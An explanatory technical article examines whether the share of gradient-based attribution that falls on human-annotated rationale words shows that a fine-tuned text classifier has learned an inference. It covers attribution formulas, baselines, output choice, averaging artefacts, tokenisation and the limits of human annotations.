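# Whether gradient-based attribution to human-annotated rationale tokens shows learned reasoning

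## What is measured, and what is it meant to show?

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (labeled "neutral"). *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the premise is "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball", the hypothesis is "There are ten children playing", and the label is contradiction. The human annotation that justifies this label consists of two words, "five" and "ten".

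Those two words are a *rationale*, the words in an input that a human annotator marked as justifying its label. If a program has learned the same task from labelled examples, anyone with access to its parameters can calculate how strongly its output reacts to a small change in each word. The result is an *attribution*, a score for each piece of the input that estimates how much it affects the output. The *rationale share* is the fraction of the total score, ignoring plus and minus signs, that falls on "five" and "ten". The pair has thirteen words, so evenly spread scores would put about 15% on the two marked ones. A rise well above that during training doesn't establish that the program has learned to compare the numbers, because a program could react strongly to both words without comparing them.

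### From words to gradients

A language model first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. It then looks up each token's *embedding*, a list of typically several hundred numbers. A *transformer*, the type of neural network behind most current language models, passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes information between positions, so the numbers at the position of "ten" can also reflect "five". A classifier adds a final step that produces one number per label, the *logit*, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. For example, logits of 2 for contradiction, 1 for neutral and 0 for entailment give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%.

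Most text classifiers start from a model already trained on a large body of general text. *Fine-tuning* trains that model further on labelled examples of one task, usually in several passes over the data, called epochs. At any point, the developer can save a copy of the parameters, called a *checkpoint*, to examine later.

A *gradient* is the rate at which an output changes as its input changes by a very small amount. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) sets out the basic recipe: look up the embeddings, run the model forward to get the logits, and differentiate the correct label's logit with respect to the embeddings. Write *f* for the contradiction logit, *e* for the embedding of "ten" and *δ* for a small nudge to that embedding. Then

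*f*(*e* + *δ*) ≈ *f*(*e*) + ∇*f*(*e*) · *δ*,

where ∇*f*(*e*) is the gradient at "ten", a list of numbers as long as the embedding itself. Several formulas exist for boiling that list down to one score per token. A high score means that a slight shift in the embedding of "ten" can move the logit a lot. Embeddings vary continuously, though, and words do not. Replacing "ten" with "five" is a jump, and the gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the starting point.

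### Where the rationales come from

Rationales were first used to train classifiers. *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) proposed that people who label a document should also highlight a few passages that significantly influenced their judgement. The dataset was 2,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. Annotators had to mark the most important words and phrases for or against seeing the film. They had to mark enough to be convincing, but did not have to find everything and could skim the plot summary. One author marked 1,800 reviews, typically highlighting eight or nine passages in each. The team then made copies of each review, each with a marked passage deleted, and trained the classifier to be less confident about the copies than about the original. Accuracy on unseen reviews rose from 88.5% to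 92.2%.

The example of the ten children belongs to e-SNLI, which Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, built on an existing collection of 570,000 inference pairs. Crowdworkers saw the premise, the hypothesis and the correct label. They highlighted the words they considered essential for that label, then wrote an explanation using the highlighted words. What they could highlight depended on the label:

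| Label | Rule for highlighting |
|---|---|
| Entailment | At least one word in the premise |
| Contradiction | At least one word in the premise and one in the hypothesis |
| Neutral | Words in the hypothesis only |

The instructions also encouraged workers to focus on the less obvious parts of a pair rather than on words that both sentences share. Each training pair has one annotation, and each validation or test pair has three. Under the rule for neutral pairs, rationales never include a word of the premise, even though nobody can tell that a pair is neutral without reading the premise.

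*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) is a dataset of about 20,000 posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab. Three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. Where the majority chose hateful or offensive, two or three people highlighted words or phrases that could justify the label. They highlighted about 5.5 tokens per post, while posts across the whole dataset average 23.4 tokens. Normal posts have no rationale, so they have no rationale share. The dataset is still used, for example in *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), which pairs it with a Portuguese counterpart.

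Much of this material reached later researchers through *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), which put seven datasets into one format. Besides the film reviews and e-SNLI, these cover reports of medical trials, factual claims to check against source texts, yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, reading comprehension that draws on several sentences, and multiple-choice questions about common sense. Average text length ranges from 16 tokens in e-SNLI to 4,761 in the trial reports. Rationales are marked as whole sentences in most of the datasets, but as shorter spans in the film reviews.

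DeYoung and colleagues define rationales as snippets that support an output. By that definition, a rationale is enough to reach the label but need not contain all the evidence, and the team had to collect exhaustive markings separately for some of the datasets. If a classifier relies on a sound but unmarked phrase in a film review, the share of its attribution that falls on rationale tokens will be low because the annotator did not mark all the evidence.

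### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two ways an explanation of a model's output can be good. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people, and researchers commonly estimate it by checking how well an attribution agrees with human rationales. *Faithfulness* is how accurately the explanation reflects the process that produced the output.

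An explanation can seem plausible to people without being at all faithful to how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions with the system than without it, but the highlights would not show which words the model used. Confusing the two properties could do harm in court, where a judge who sees a persuasive but unfaithful explanation for a prediction of reoffending may believe that it describes the model's grounds.

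Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that no test of faithfulness should rely on human judgements of the explanation or on human-provided gold labels, because knowing how a person would solve the task does not show how the model solves it. DeYoung and colleagues agree that a match with human rationales does not establish that the model relied on them. The position has not changed since. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), treats agreement with human highlights as a proxy for plausibility and describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

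The rationale share compares attribution computed from the model with tokens marked by people, and a high value means that the two agree. How much this agreement reveals about the model depends on how faithful the attribution is, which cannot be determined by adding annotators. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, and that a method may be faithful enough for one model, task or type of input but not for another. Testing faithfulness on the classifier being studied is therefore more useful than judging gradient methods in general.

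### Shortcuts and the four claims

This measurement matters because classifiers often get the right answer without making the intended inference. They can instead rely on a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without that inference. The sentence pairs that e-SNLI is built on contain many shortcuts. Camburu and colleagues cite earlier findings that "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictory hypotheses, while "animal" and "outdoors" usually accompany entailment. A model given only the hypothesis can label 67% of test pairs correctly, about twice the rate of guessing among three labels.

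A *learned inference* is a computation that relates the relevant parts of the input as the task requires, and still works when surface cues change. In the example of the ten children, the inference is a comparison of two counts of the same group. If the premise began with "Ten children" instead of "Five children", the label should switch to entailment, even though the hypothesis is unchanged. A model that had only learned to associate "ten" in the hypothesis with contradiction would get the new pair wrong.

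Researchers do use rationales to tell these cases apart. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, describe them as a tool for assessing whether a model learns a label for the right reasons or relies on shortcuts peculiar to the dataset. Fayyaz and colleagues, who found attributions closer to human rationales after fine-tuning, suggest cautiously that the models may be attending to words much as people do. Such readings run together four claims, each stronger than the one before:

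1. Attribution falls on the marked words.
2. The model's output depends on the marked words.
3. The model combines the marked words in the way the task requires.
4. The model also does this on new kinds of input.

The rationale share observes only the first. Everything else is argument, and each step needs its own support.

The gradient describes how the model's output responds to very small changes in a word's embedding. It shows that the output depends on the word "ten" only if it also indicates what happens when "ten" is removed or replaced with another word. A researcher can check this by making the change and running the model again.

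A model can depend on both words without comparing them. It might count "five" as weak evidence for contradiction and "ten" as strong evidence, and add the two. The attribution would then look the same as if the model had compared the words. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that reading a heat-map of word scores as an explanation assumes that different parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption they report as common in the literature but do not endorse. It fits natural language inference poorly, because "ten" signals a contradiction only in combination with "five". Sun makes the same objection with a fact-checking example about the Rodney King riots, where high scores on "Rodney" cannot show whether the model matched the name in the claim with the name in the evidence. Methods that score pairs of tokens or phrases exist for this reason, but a rationale share built from single-token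 scores does not measure whether the model related the words to each other.

Even a model that does make a comparison might do so only in a narrow range of cases. It could handle "five" against "ten" but fail on "a dozen", or on pairs that conflict in colour or place. Only tests on inputs unlike the training data can reveal such failures.

### The case for the measure

Even so, the share has considerable practical advantages. In its simplest form, it takes one forward and one backward pass through the model per example, whereas deleting tokens one at a time takes a separate run for each token. It also needs no separate explainer model. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, tracked gradient attributions over five epochs of fine-tuning, using 500 validation examples and a single consumer graphics card. Developers can calculate the share from saved checkpoints, so they can decide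 to measure it after training.

Gradient-based attribution requires the model's weights. Fayyaz and colleagues computed attributions for three open models of seven to eight billion parameters through ten epochs of fine-tuning, but could only prompt GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to list the words important to their answers. When outsiders can reach a model only through prompts, only its developer can compute the attributions.

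Agreement between gradient-based attribution and human rationales is worth measuring mainly because it can differ between models with similar accuracy. In *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align*, Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020) compared eight inference models on a similar measure. They scored each token using integrated gradients, a method that accumulates gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. They then correlated these scores with whether the token appeared in a person's written explanation, and subtracted the correlation obtained with an explanation of some other example. BERT-base scored 0.21 with an accuracy of 48.0%, while RoBERTa-base, a closely related model, scored 0.11 with 50.5%. Across all eight models, accuracy did not predict alignment with the explanations. Prasad and colleagues hoped that well-aligned models would less often be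 right for the wrong reasons, but their figures cannot confirm this because they come from examples that the models got wrong, and from words in written explanations instead of highlighted ones.

Dhayalkar's planted shortcut is a more direct demonstration, though it involves no human rationales. In 80% of the training examples, an artificial token at the front revealed the label, while the validation examples had no such token. The fraction of attribution on the planted token peaked around the third epoch. At that point DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, still classified 88% of clean film-review sentences correctly, against 90% in the run without the planted token, so accuracy alone gave little sign of a problem. Dhayalkar warns that the curves depend on the choice of attribution method and that the analysis does not address compositional reasoning, which comparing "five" with "ten"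 requires. The planted token was also an easier case because it had no legitimate bearing on a review's sentiment, so any reliance on it was a shortcut. The word "ten" is legitimate evidence but could also serve as a shortcut cue, and attribution to it is compatible with either use.

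## How is the gradient share on rationale tokens computed?

For one labelled example and one checkpoint, the researcher picks one number *F* from the model's output, such as the contradiction logit. Backpropagation, the procedure that supplies gradients during training, then gives the gradient of *F* at each token's embedding. In training, gradients would go on to change the parameters. Here the parameters stay fixed, and a formula reduces the gradient at each token *i* to a single score *a*ᵢ. The rationale share depends only on the sizes of these scores:

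share = (sum of |*a*ᵢ| over the rationale tokens) ÷ (sum of |*a*ᵢ| over all tokens)

The *base rate* is the fraction of tokens that belong to the rationale, which is the share they would get if attribution were spread evenly. The *enrichment* is the gradient share divided by the base rate, so an enrichment of 1 means that rationale tokens get the same average attribution as other tokens.

The pair about the children playing soccer has thirteen words, each treated here as one token. Using invented scores, the marked words "five" and "ten" get 0.9 and 1.1, and the other eleven words get 4.0 in total. The share is 2.0 ÷ 6.0, or 0.33. The base rate is 2/13, or about 0.15, so the enrichment is about 2.2. The marked words get more than twice what they would if attribution were spread evenly, but two thirds of it still falls on unmarked words.

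Research on images uses the same ratio, which Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) call relevance mass accuracy in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. They asked a model questions about computer-generated scenes, such as what material a tiny cyan sphere is made of, and calculated the share of attribution that fell on that object's pixels. The program that generated the scenes and questions also recorded which objects mattered. Natural text has no such record, so annotators have to supply it.

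### From a gradient to a score

Write *g*ᵢ for the gradient at token *i* and *e*ᵢ for its embedding. The simplest score is the length of the gradient, or *gradient norm*:

*a*ᵢ = ‖*g*ᵢ‖ = √(*g*ᵢ₁² + *g*ᵢ₂² + …)

The L2 norm of the gradient is the fastest rate at which *F* can change when the embedding moves a small distance in any direction. Using it to measure importance assumes that the steepest direction is relevant, although that direction may not lead towards the embedding of any real word. A common variant is the L1 norm, which sums the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

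*Gradient×input* takes the embedding itself into account:

*a*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ · *e*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ₁*e*ᵢ₁ + *g*ᵢ₂*e*ᵢ₂ + …

It estimates how far *F* would fall if a vector of zeros replaced the embedding. The estimate assumes that a zero vector represents a missing word and that *F* is nearly linear between the embedding and zero. *GAUGE* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approximation in a classifier designed to handle missing inputs, and derives a bound on its error. The error is at most ½*H*‖*e*ᵢ‖², where *H* is the greatest curvature of *F* between the embedding and zero. The bound grows with the square of the distance, so an approximation that works for a small change to the embedding can be poor for removing it completely.

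*Integrated gradients* deals with curvature by sampling gradients along the way. The researcher chooses a baseline input *b* that is supposed to carry no information, and the method follows a straight line from the baseline to the real input *e*:

*a*ᵢ = (*e*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢ*F*(*b* + *α*(*e* − *b*)) d*α*

Here ∇ᵢ*F* is the gradient at token *i* for a point partway along the line. In practice, software averages the gradients at perhaps 100 points. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, shows that the scores add up to the difference between *F* at the input and *F* at the baseline, a property called completeness. The method relies on the baseline being a sensible point of comparison and on the model behaving informatively at the points in between, which don't correspond to any text.

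Completeness no longer holds once attributions are converted to a share, because the denominator sums their absolute values. If two tokens score +3 and −1, they account for a change of 2 in the output, but the denominator is 4. A share of 0.33 from integrated gradients therefore does not mean that the rationale accounts for a third of the change in the output.

A token's score depends heavily on how its gradient is reduced to one number. For an embedding of (1, 0.5) and a gradient of (3, −4), the gradient's L2 norm is 5, its L1 norm is 7, and the average of its entries is −0.5. Gradient×input gives 3 − 2 = 1, because the two products partly cancel. Shi and colleagues avoid this cancellation by adding the absolute values of the products, which gives 5 here.

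In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) tested how the method of combining gradient×input products into word scores affects agreement with human highlights, using BERT classifiers on e-SNLI. They measured agreement by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when rationale words rank above the others. Averaging the products for each word gave 0.395, while taking the square root of their summed squares gave 0.651 with the same models, sentences and highlights.

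Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining an image's three colour channels and reported the highest-scoring one for each attribution method. That is reasonable for comparing methods at their best. But in a study of whether a classifier has learned an inference, picking the reduction that gives the highest share would inflate the result, so the researcher should choose the reduction before looking at the shares.

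### Baselines and signs

For text, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests a zero embedding as the baseline. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor* describes a drawback of zero baselines in images. Because the formula multiplies by *e*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ, any feature close to the baseline gets almost no score, whatever its role, so attribution with a black baseline mostly misses dark objects. A word whose embedding lies near the baseline would also get almost no score.

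The zero point is also arbitrary. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two handwritten-digit recognition networks that behave identically, except that one takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Plain gradients are the same for both networks, but gradient×input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline differ.

Common alternatives for text are the average embedding and the embeddings of the special tokens that stand for masked words or padding. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted a token that gave away the label and recorded how often integrated gradients ranked it first in BERT classifiers:

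| Baseline | Short film-review sentences | Full-length film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Zero embedding | 29% | 59% |
| Mask token | 71% | 99% |
| Padding token | 79% | 28% |

No baseline performed best on both datasets. Raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference, so the variation comes from the baseline rather than from error in approximating the integral. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that an attribution is meaningful only relative to choices such as the baseline and the path, and they propose a checklist for reporting those choices.

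Gradient×input and integrated gradients also give signed scores. A positive score means that the word's embedding, compared with zero or the baseline, raises *F*. If a classifier wrongly treated "ten" as evidence against contradiction, the word might score −1.1. With the sign dropped, that score would add as much to the rationale share as +1.1. The share can therefore rise while the classifier becomes more wrong about what the marked words imply.

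Keeping the signs in the ratio does not solve the problem, because the rationale's share can then exceed 100%. If the rationale words "ten" and "five" score +1.1 and −0.9 and the other words add up to −0.1, the signed ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.1, or 200%. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024), a study of image classifiers, instead divides the positive attribution inside the marked region by all the positive attribution. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) assesses supporting evidence and counter-evidence separately before combining them. Either approach could work for text with gradient×input or integrated gradients. The gradient norm is never negative, so it cannot distinguish supporting evidence from counter-evidence.

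### Which output to differentiate

*F* can be a logit, a probability, or the *loss*, which is the penalty that training is meant to reduce. For classifiers, the loss is usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the correct label.

With only two labels the choice among these matters little. Let *m* be the margin, the correct label's logit minus the other one. The probability depends on *m* alone, and the chain rule gives

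∇*p* = *p*(1 − *p*)∇*m*  and  ∇(loss) = −(1 − *p*)∇*m*

If *p* is 0.9, the gradient of the probability at every token is 0.09 times the gradient of the margin, and the gradient of the loss is −0.1 times it. These factors cancel between the numerator and denominator of the share, so margin, probability and loss give the same share under both the gradient norm and gradient×input. A single logit from a classifier with two output logits is a different quantity and may give a different share.

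Integrated gradients is an exception even with two labels, because *p* changes along the path and the gradient at each point is multiplied by its own factor. Bastings and colleagues tested classifiers with two labels and one underlying score, and found that switching from the logit to the probability made no real difference to the other gradient methods. For integrated gradients with the mask baseline, the switch cut how often the planted token ranked first on the short sentences from 71% to 48%.

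Natural language inference has three labels. Write *z* for a logit and *c* for the correct label. The gradient of the loss is then

∇(loss) = −(1 − *p*꜀)(∇*z*꜀ − *q*₁∇*z*₁ − *q*₂∇*z*₂)

where 1 and 2 are the two wrong labels, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are their probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. The factor in front cancels from the share as before. What remains compares the correct label's logit with a weighted average of its rivals. With the earlier probabilities of 67% for contradiction, 24% for neutral and 9% for entailment, the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. The probability of the correct label still gives the same share as the loss, since their gradients differ only by a factor of −*p*꜀. The contradiction logit on its own can give another share, because it leaves the rivals out.

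In an invented example, nudging "ten" raises only the contradiction logit, at a rate of 1, while nudging "children" raises all three logits at a rate of 1. The gradient of the contradiction logit is therefore the same for both words. The bracket in the loss gradient is 1 for "ten" but 1 − 0.73 − 0.27 = 0 for "children", because raising all logits equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. Of the attribution shared between these two words, "ten" receives half when the gradient is taken from the contradiction logit and all of it when the gradient is taken from the loss.

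*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) turns this into a general objection to logit gradients. Adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the classifier's predictions, its loss and the gradients of its loss unchanged, because the probabilities depend only on differences between logits. But it changes the gradient of each logit by the gradient of the added function. A function that varied steeply with the embedding of "ten" and with nothing else could therefore push the logit-based rationale share close to 1 without changing any prediction.

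This proves that such functions can be added, but does not imply that ordinary training adds them. Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that logit gradients usually look so orderly because a network's logits also come to encode what typical inputs of each class look like, and the gradients reflect this as well as the boundary between classes. If so, a logit-based share could rise because "ten" is typical of contradictory pairs, without "ten" becoming more important to the choice between labels.

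A logit is the natural choice for seeing the evidence for one class in isolation. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), which generated images that a network would score highly for a given class, used logits (unnormalised class scores) because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) similarly notes that a drop in one class's probability may mean less evidence for it or more evidence for something else. But an inference classifier decides by comparing labels, and margins capture that comparison without the arbitrary part that the logits share.

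Margins are also better for comparing checkpoints. In the loss, the weights *q*₁ and *q*₂ depend on the probability the model assigns to each wrong answer, so they shift during training. This can change the share even if the gradients of all three logits stay fixed. Computing separate shares, one for contradiction against neutral and one for contradiction against entailment, avoids this problem and takes little extra work.

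The choice of which output to differentiate may have little effect in practice. On e-SNLI, Zaman and Belinkov compared the score of the model's top prediction with the loss for the correct label. With the gradient norm, mean average precision was 0.653 for the score and 0.655 for the loss, but with a version of integrated gradients it was 0.633 and 0.599. For image classifiers, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient-based methods varied considerably between logits and probabilities.

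Those e-SNLI comparisons also changed which label the output referred to whenever the model was wrong. The predicted label is the natural target for explaining a decision, but it can flip between checkpoints, and the share would then jump because *F* had switched to another label. Dhayalkar used the correct label throughout. This keeps the target constant, but early in training it sometimes means measuring support for a label the model doesn't predict.

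### Confident examples and averages

The factor 1 − *p* cancels only within one example. As a classifier becomes confident, the gradient of its loss shrinks towards zero (saturation), so Shi and colleagues differentiate the logit of the predicted class. Researchers who use the loss need to be careful about how they combine examples.

One way is to pool: add up the attribution on all rationale tokens in the dataset and divide by the attribution on all tokens. The other is to calculate a share for each example and average the shares. Consider two invented examples with two possible labels, in which the margin gives a total attribution of 6.0 each:

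| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale share | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Probability of the correct label | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Total attribution from the loss | 2.40 | 0.06 |
| Rationale attribution from the loss | 0.48 | 0.036 |

The average of the two shares is 0.40. The pooled share is only 0.516 ÷ 2.46, or 0.21, because the uncertain example A has forty times the weight of the confident example B. If training continues until the model is 99% sure of A as well, and neither example's own share changes, the pooled share rises to 0.40. A plot of the pooled share across checkpoints would make the gradients look as if they were shifting toward the rationale tokens, even though the model had only become more confident in its answer to A.

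Averaging per-example shares avoids this artefact. Dhayalkar does this for the planted tokens, using the same examples at every checkpoint so that changes reflect the model and not the sample. The drawback is that an example with tiny, noisy gradients counts as much as any other. Pooling margin-based scores would distort the result less than pooling losses, but examples with large gradients would still dominate.

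To avoid dividing by zero, programs often add a small constant *ε* to the denominator of each example's share, as Dhayalkar does, but this distorts the share when the total attribution is very small. The constant is harmless when the total is 6.0. But suppose a researcher differentiates the loss, and confidence shrinks every score in the five/ten example by a factor of ten million. The rationale tokens then have 2 × 10⁻⁷ out of a total of 6 × 10⁻⁷. With *ε* set to 10⁻⁶, the share is 2 ÷ 16, or 0.125, instead of 0.33. This is below the base rate, although the proportions between the words are unchanged. Since confidence usually grows during training, the error also grows from one checkpoint to the next. Differentiating the margin instead prevents most of it. A researcher can also leave *ε* out, exclude examples whose total is zero and report how many there were.

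### Words, fragments and separators

People mark whole words, which a model may receive as several tokens. If the premise had read "Twenty-five children", BERT would split the number into "twenty", a hyphen and "five", making fifteen tokens with four in the rationale. This would raise the base rate from 0.15 to 0.27. If the marked number still had a total score of 0.9 and nothing else changed, the share would stay at 0.33 but the enrichment would fall from 2.2 to 1.25.

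The share can be computed over words or tokens, provided that the base rate uses the same unit. A word-level analysis sums the scores of each word's tokens and counts words, while a token-level analysis gives each token its word's rationale label and counts tokens. Kamp and colleagues note that rationale labels differ between models because their tokenisers split text differently, so word-level counts are safer for comparing models.

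Merging fragments is more complicated when their scores have opposite signs. Scores of +0.5 and −0.4 contribute 0.1 if the program adds them before taking the absolute value, and 0.9 if it takes the absolute values first. Zaman and Belinkov face a similar problem when they compare translations, where they add the scores of the German words "20" and "Uhr" to match the English "8pm". Neither order is always right, but switching it between checkpoints or models would create artificial differences between them.

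Models also receive special tokens that are not words and that annotators cannot mark. BERT's input begins with one, whose final vector usually feeds the classifier, and has a separator token after the premise and another after the hypothesis. Adding these three tokens to the five/ten example brings the total to sixteen and the base rate to 0.125. If their combined score were 2.0, the share would fall to 2.0 ÷ 8.0, or 0.25, and the enrichment to 2.0.

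Leaving out special tokens makes sense when the aim is to compare words with one another, but it can hide a real change. If attribution moved from content words to separators during training, the share among the remaining words might not change. Reporting the attribution on special tokens separately would show this shift. Padding, which makes all inputs in a batch equally long, should never count, since otherwise the base rate would depend on the length of the longest input in the batch.

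### Other measures of agreement

The rationale share uses the sizes of the scores, while most other measures use only their order or pick out the top few tokens. In the invented example, if the highest-scoring unmarked word is "children" in the hypothesis, with 1.0, and all the other unmarked words score 0.6 or less, the order is "ten", "children", "five", and then the rest.

*Top-k F1* selects the *k* highest-scoring tokens and takes the harmonic mean of two fractions, the fraction of selected tokens that are in the rationale and the fraction of rationale tokens that are selected. When *k* equals the length of the rationale, the two fractions are equal and match what Arras and colleagues call relevance rank accuracy. *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen rationale token scores higher than a randomly chosen other token.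 *AUPRC*, the area under the precision–recall curve, gives more weight to the top of the ranking than AUC does. Researchers often estimate AUPRC with average precision. For each rationale token, they compute the fraction of tokens ranked at or above it that belong to the rationale, then average these fractions.

| Measure | Value in the example | Average if the scores are shuffled |
|---|---|---|
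| Rationale share | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Top-2 F1 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Average precision | 0.83 | 0.31 |

The same attribution looks mediocre or nearly perfect depending on the measure. At an AUC of 0.95, only one of 22 word pairs is in the wrong order, but most of the attribution can still lie outside the rationale.

The share can change even when the ranking doesn't. If the score of "ten" rose from 1.1 to 5.0, the share would rise from 0.33 to 0.60, while the other three measures would stay the same. This is useful if the sizes of the scores are meaningful, but a single extreme token can dominate the share. The share also depends on the scale of the scores. Arras and colleagues include variants that square the gradients. Squaring the scores in the example, with plausible values for the remaining words, raises the share from 0.33 to about 0.48 and the enrichment from 2.2 to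 3.1, without changing the ranking.

Measures with a cut-off are easy to explain, but they don't capture degrees of importance and they depend on where the cut-off lies, as *Disagreeing Rationales* points out. Its results for hate-speech classifiers, which use attention weights instead of gradients, show how far the measures can diverge. One training method produced a token-level F1 of 0.50 and an AUPRC of 0.75 when it used the tokens that most annotators had marked. When it used every token that any annotator had marked, F1 rose slightly to 0.53 but AUPRC fell to 0.24. Which version appears to match people better therefore depends on the measure.

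A rationale share is therefore best reported with at least one ranking measure. If both rise between two checkpoints, the finding does not depend on a few extreme scores. If only the share rises, the model may just have become more sensitive to words that already ranked highest.

### Why raw shares do not transfer between datasets

Rationales cover much more of the text in some datasets than in others. Kamp and colleagues report the average density of rationale tokens for six datasets, ranging from 0.01 to 0.46. The table also shows what a gradient share of 0.33 would mean in each dataset and the highest possible enrichment, which a model would reach if all its attribution fell on the rationale.

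| Dataset | Task | Rationale density | Enrichment at a share of 0.33 | Maximum enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Sentiment of film-review snippets | 0.46 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| AURC-8 | Whether a sentence makes an argument | 0.41 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| e-SNLI | Natural language inference | 0.21 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| HateXplain | Hateful, offensive or normal posts | 0.19 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| CoNLL-NER | Whether a type of name occurs | 0.07 | 4.7 | 14 |
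| CoNLL-chunk | Whether a type of phrase occurs | 0.01 | 33 | 100 |

On the film-review snippets, a share of 0.33 means that the gradients are weighted towards words outside the rationale. On CoNLL-chunk, the same share means that they are strongly concentrated on very few tokens. The enrichment there could be anywhere from 22 to 66, because a density that rounds to 0.01 could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015.

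Enrichment corrects for the base rate, but its maximum differs between datasets, so a value of 2 is close to the maximum on SST and unremarkable on CoNLL-chunk. One remedy is to calculate (share − base rate) ÷ (1 − base rate), which is 0 when the share equals the base rate and 1 when all of the gradient falls on rationale tokens. The five/ten example then scores 0.21. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026), a software package for testing attributions on time series, offers a similar normalisation for AUC and AUPRC to remove the effect of how much of the input is marked.

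Even within one dataset, the enrichment depends on whether it is averaged across examples or calculated from the average share and average base rate. Suppose two examples both have a share of 0.30, with base rates of 0.10 and 0.50. Their enrichments are 3.0 and 0.6, which average 1.8. Dividing the average share by the average base rate gives 1.0, which means no preference. The average of ratios is heavily influenced by examples with one or two marked words in a long text, where a small absolute change in the share produces a large change in enrichment. The ratio of averages is more stable, but it can hide a preference that exists only in examples with short rationales.

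## How good a standard are the human annotations?

The rationale share depends on which words the annotators marked, so changing the annotators can change it even if the model stays the same. A mark on "ten" records that one person, following one set of instructions, thought the word helped to justify a label. The e-SNLI crowdworkers saw the label before highlighting, and *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) points out that other people had chosen it. The highlights therefore show how someone would defend the label "contradiction", which may differ from what led the original annotators to choose it. For HateXplain, Mathew and colleagues tried to have the original labeller highlight the words, but this was not always possible.

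People who label and explain the same sentence pair can reason differently. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, studied two inference datasets in which the same person gave both the label and the explanation. They sorted the explanations into eight kinds of reasoning, such as logical conflict or inference from world knowledge, using a scheme that *LiTEx* (2025) developed on 1,002 e-SNLI pairs. When four annotators all chose the same label, the overlap between their kinds of reasoning averaged 0.62 in one dataset and 0.76 in the other, where 1 means identical. One annotator inferred from world knowledge in 54% of explanations, while two others did so in 16% and 20%. These figures describe written explanations, but people who justify a label differently are also likely to highlight different words.

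### Enough words or all of them

Ordinary rationales only need enough evidence to support the label, so they can leave out other valid evidence. DeYoung and colleagues also collected exhaustive rationales, which cover much more of the text. In the validation reviews, coverage rises from 7.45% with the original rationales to 19.10% with the exhaustive ones. In the trial reports, it rises from 1.38% to 4.47%. The exhaustive figures come from fewer documents, so part of the increase may reflect which documents were included rather than the instruction to mark all the evidence.

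Suppose a classifier spreads its attribution evenly over all the valid evidence in a film review and ignores everything else. If the original marks are part of the exhaustive ones, it would get these scores:

| | Original marks | Exhaustive marks |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Rationale share | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| Enrichment | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Maximum enrichment | 13.4 | 5.2 |

To get a share of 1.00 on the original marks, the classifier would have to ignore about three fifths of the valid evidence. Its enrichment is 5.2 in both columns, because the share and the base rate fall by the same proportion on the original marks. That is the best possible score when all the valid evidence is marked, but it looks mediocre on the original marks because their lower base rate allows a higher maximum.

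The instructions also affect how many words annotators mark. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, crowdworkers annotated 100 short film reviews under seven different instructions, with three workers per review. They marked 21% of the words when asked which words would lower their confidence in the label if removed, and 45% when shown examples with long highlighted phrases. The maximum enrichment is therefore 4.8 in the first case and 2.2 in the second.

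The experiment then compared the marks with attributions from a single BERT classifier. Agreement was measured with Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Integrated gradients scored 0.47 against the marks from the removal question and 0.34 against the marks from the long-phrase examples. The gradient norm scored 0.42 and 0.41, respectively. Which attribution method appeared to match people better therefore depended on the instructions.

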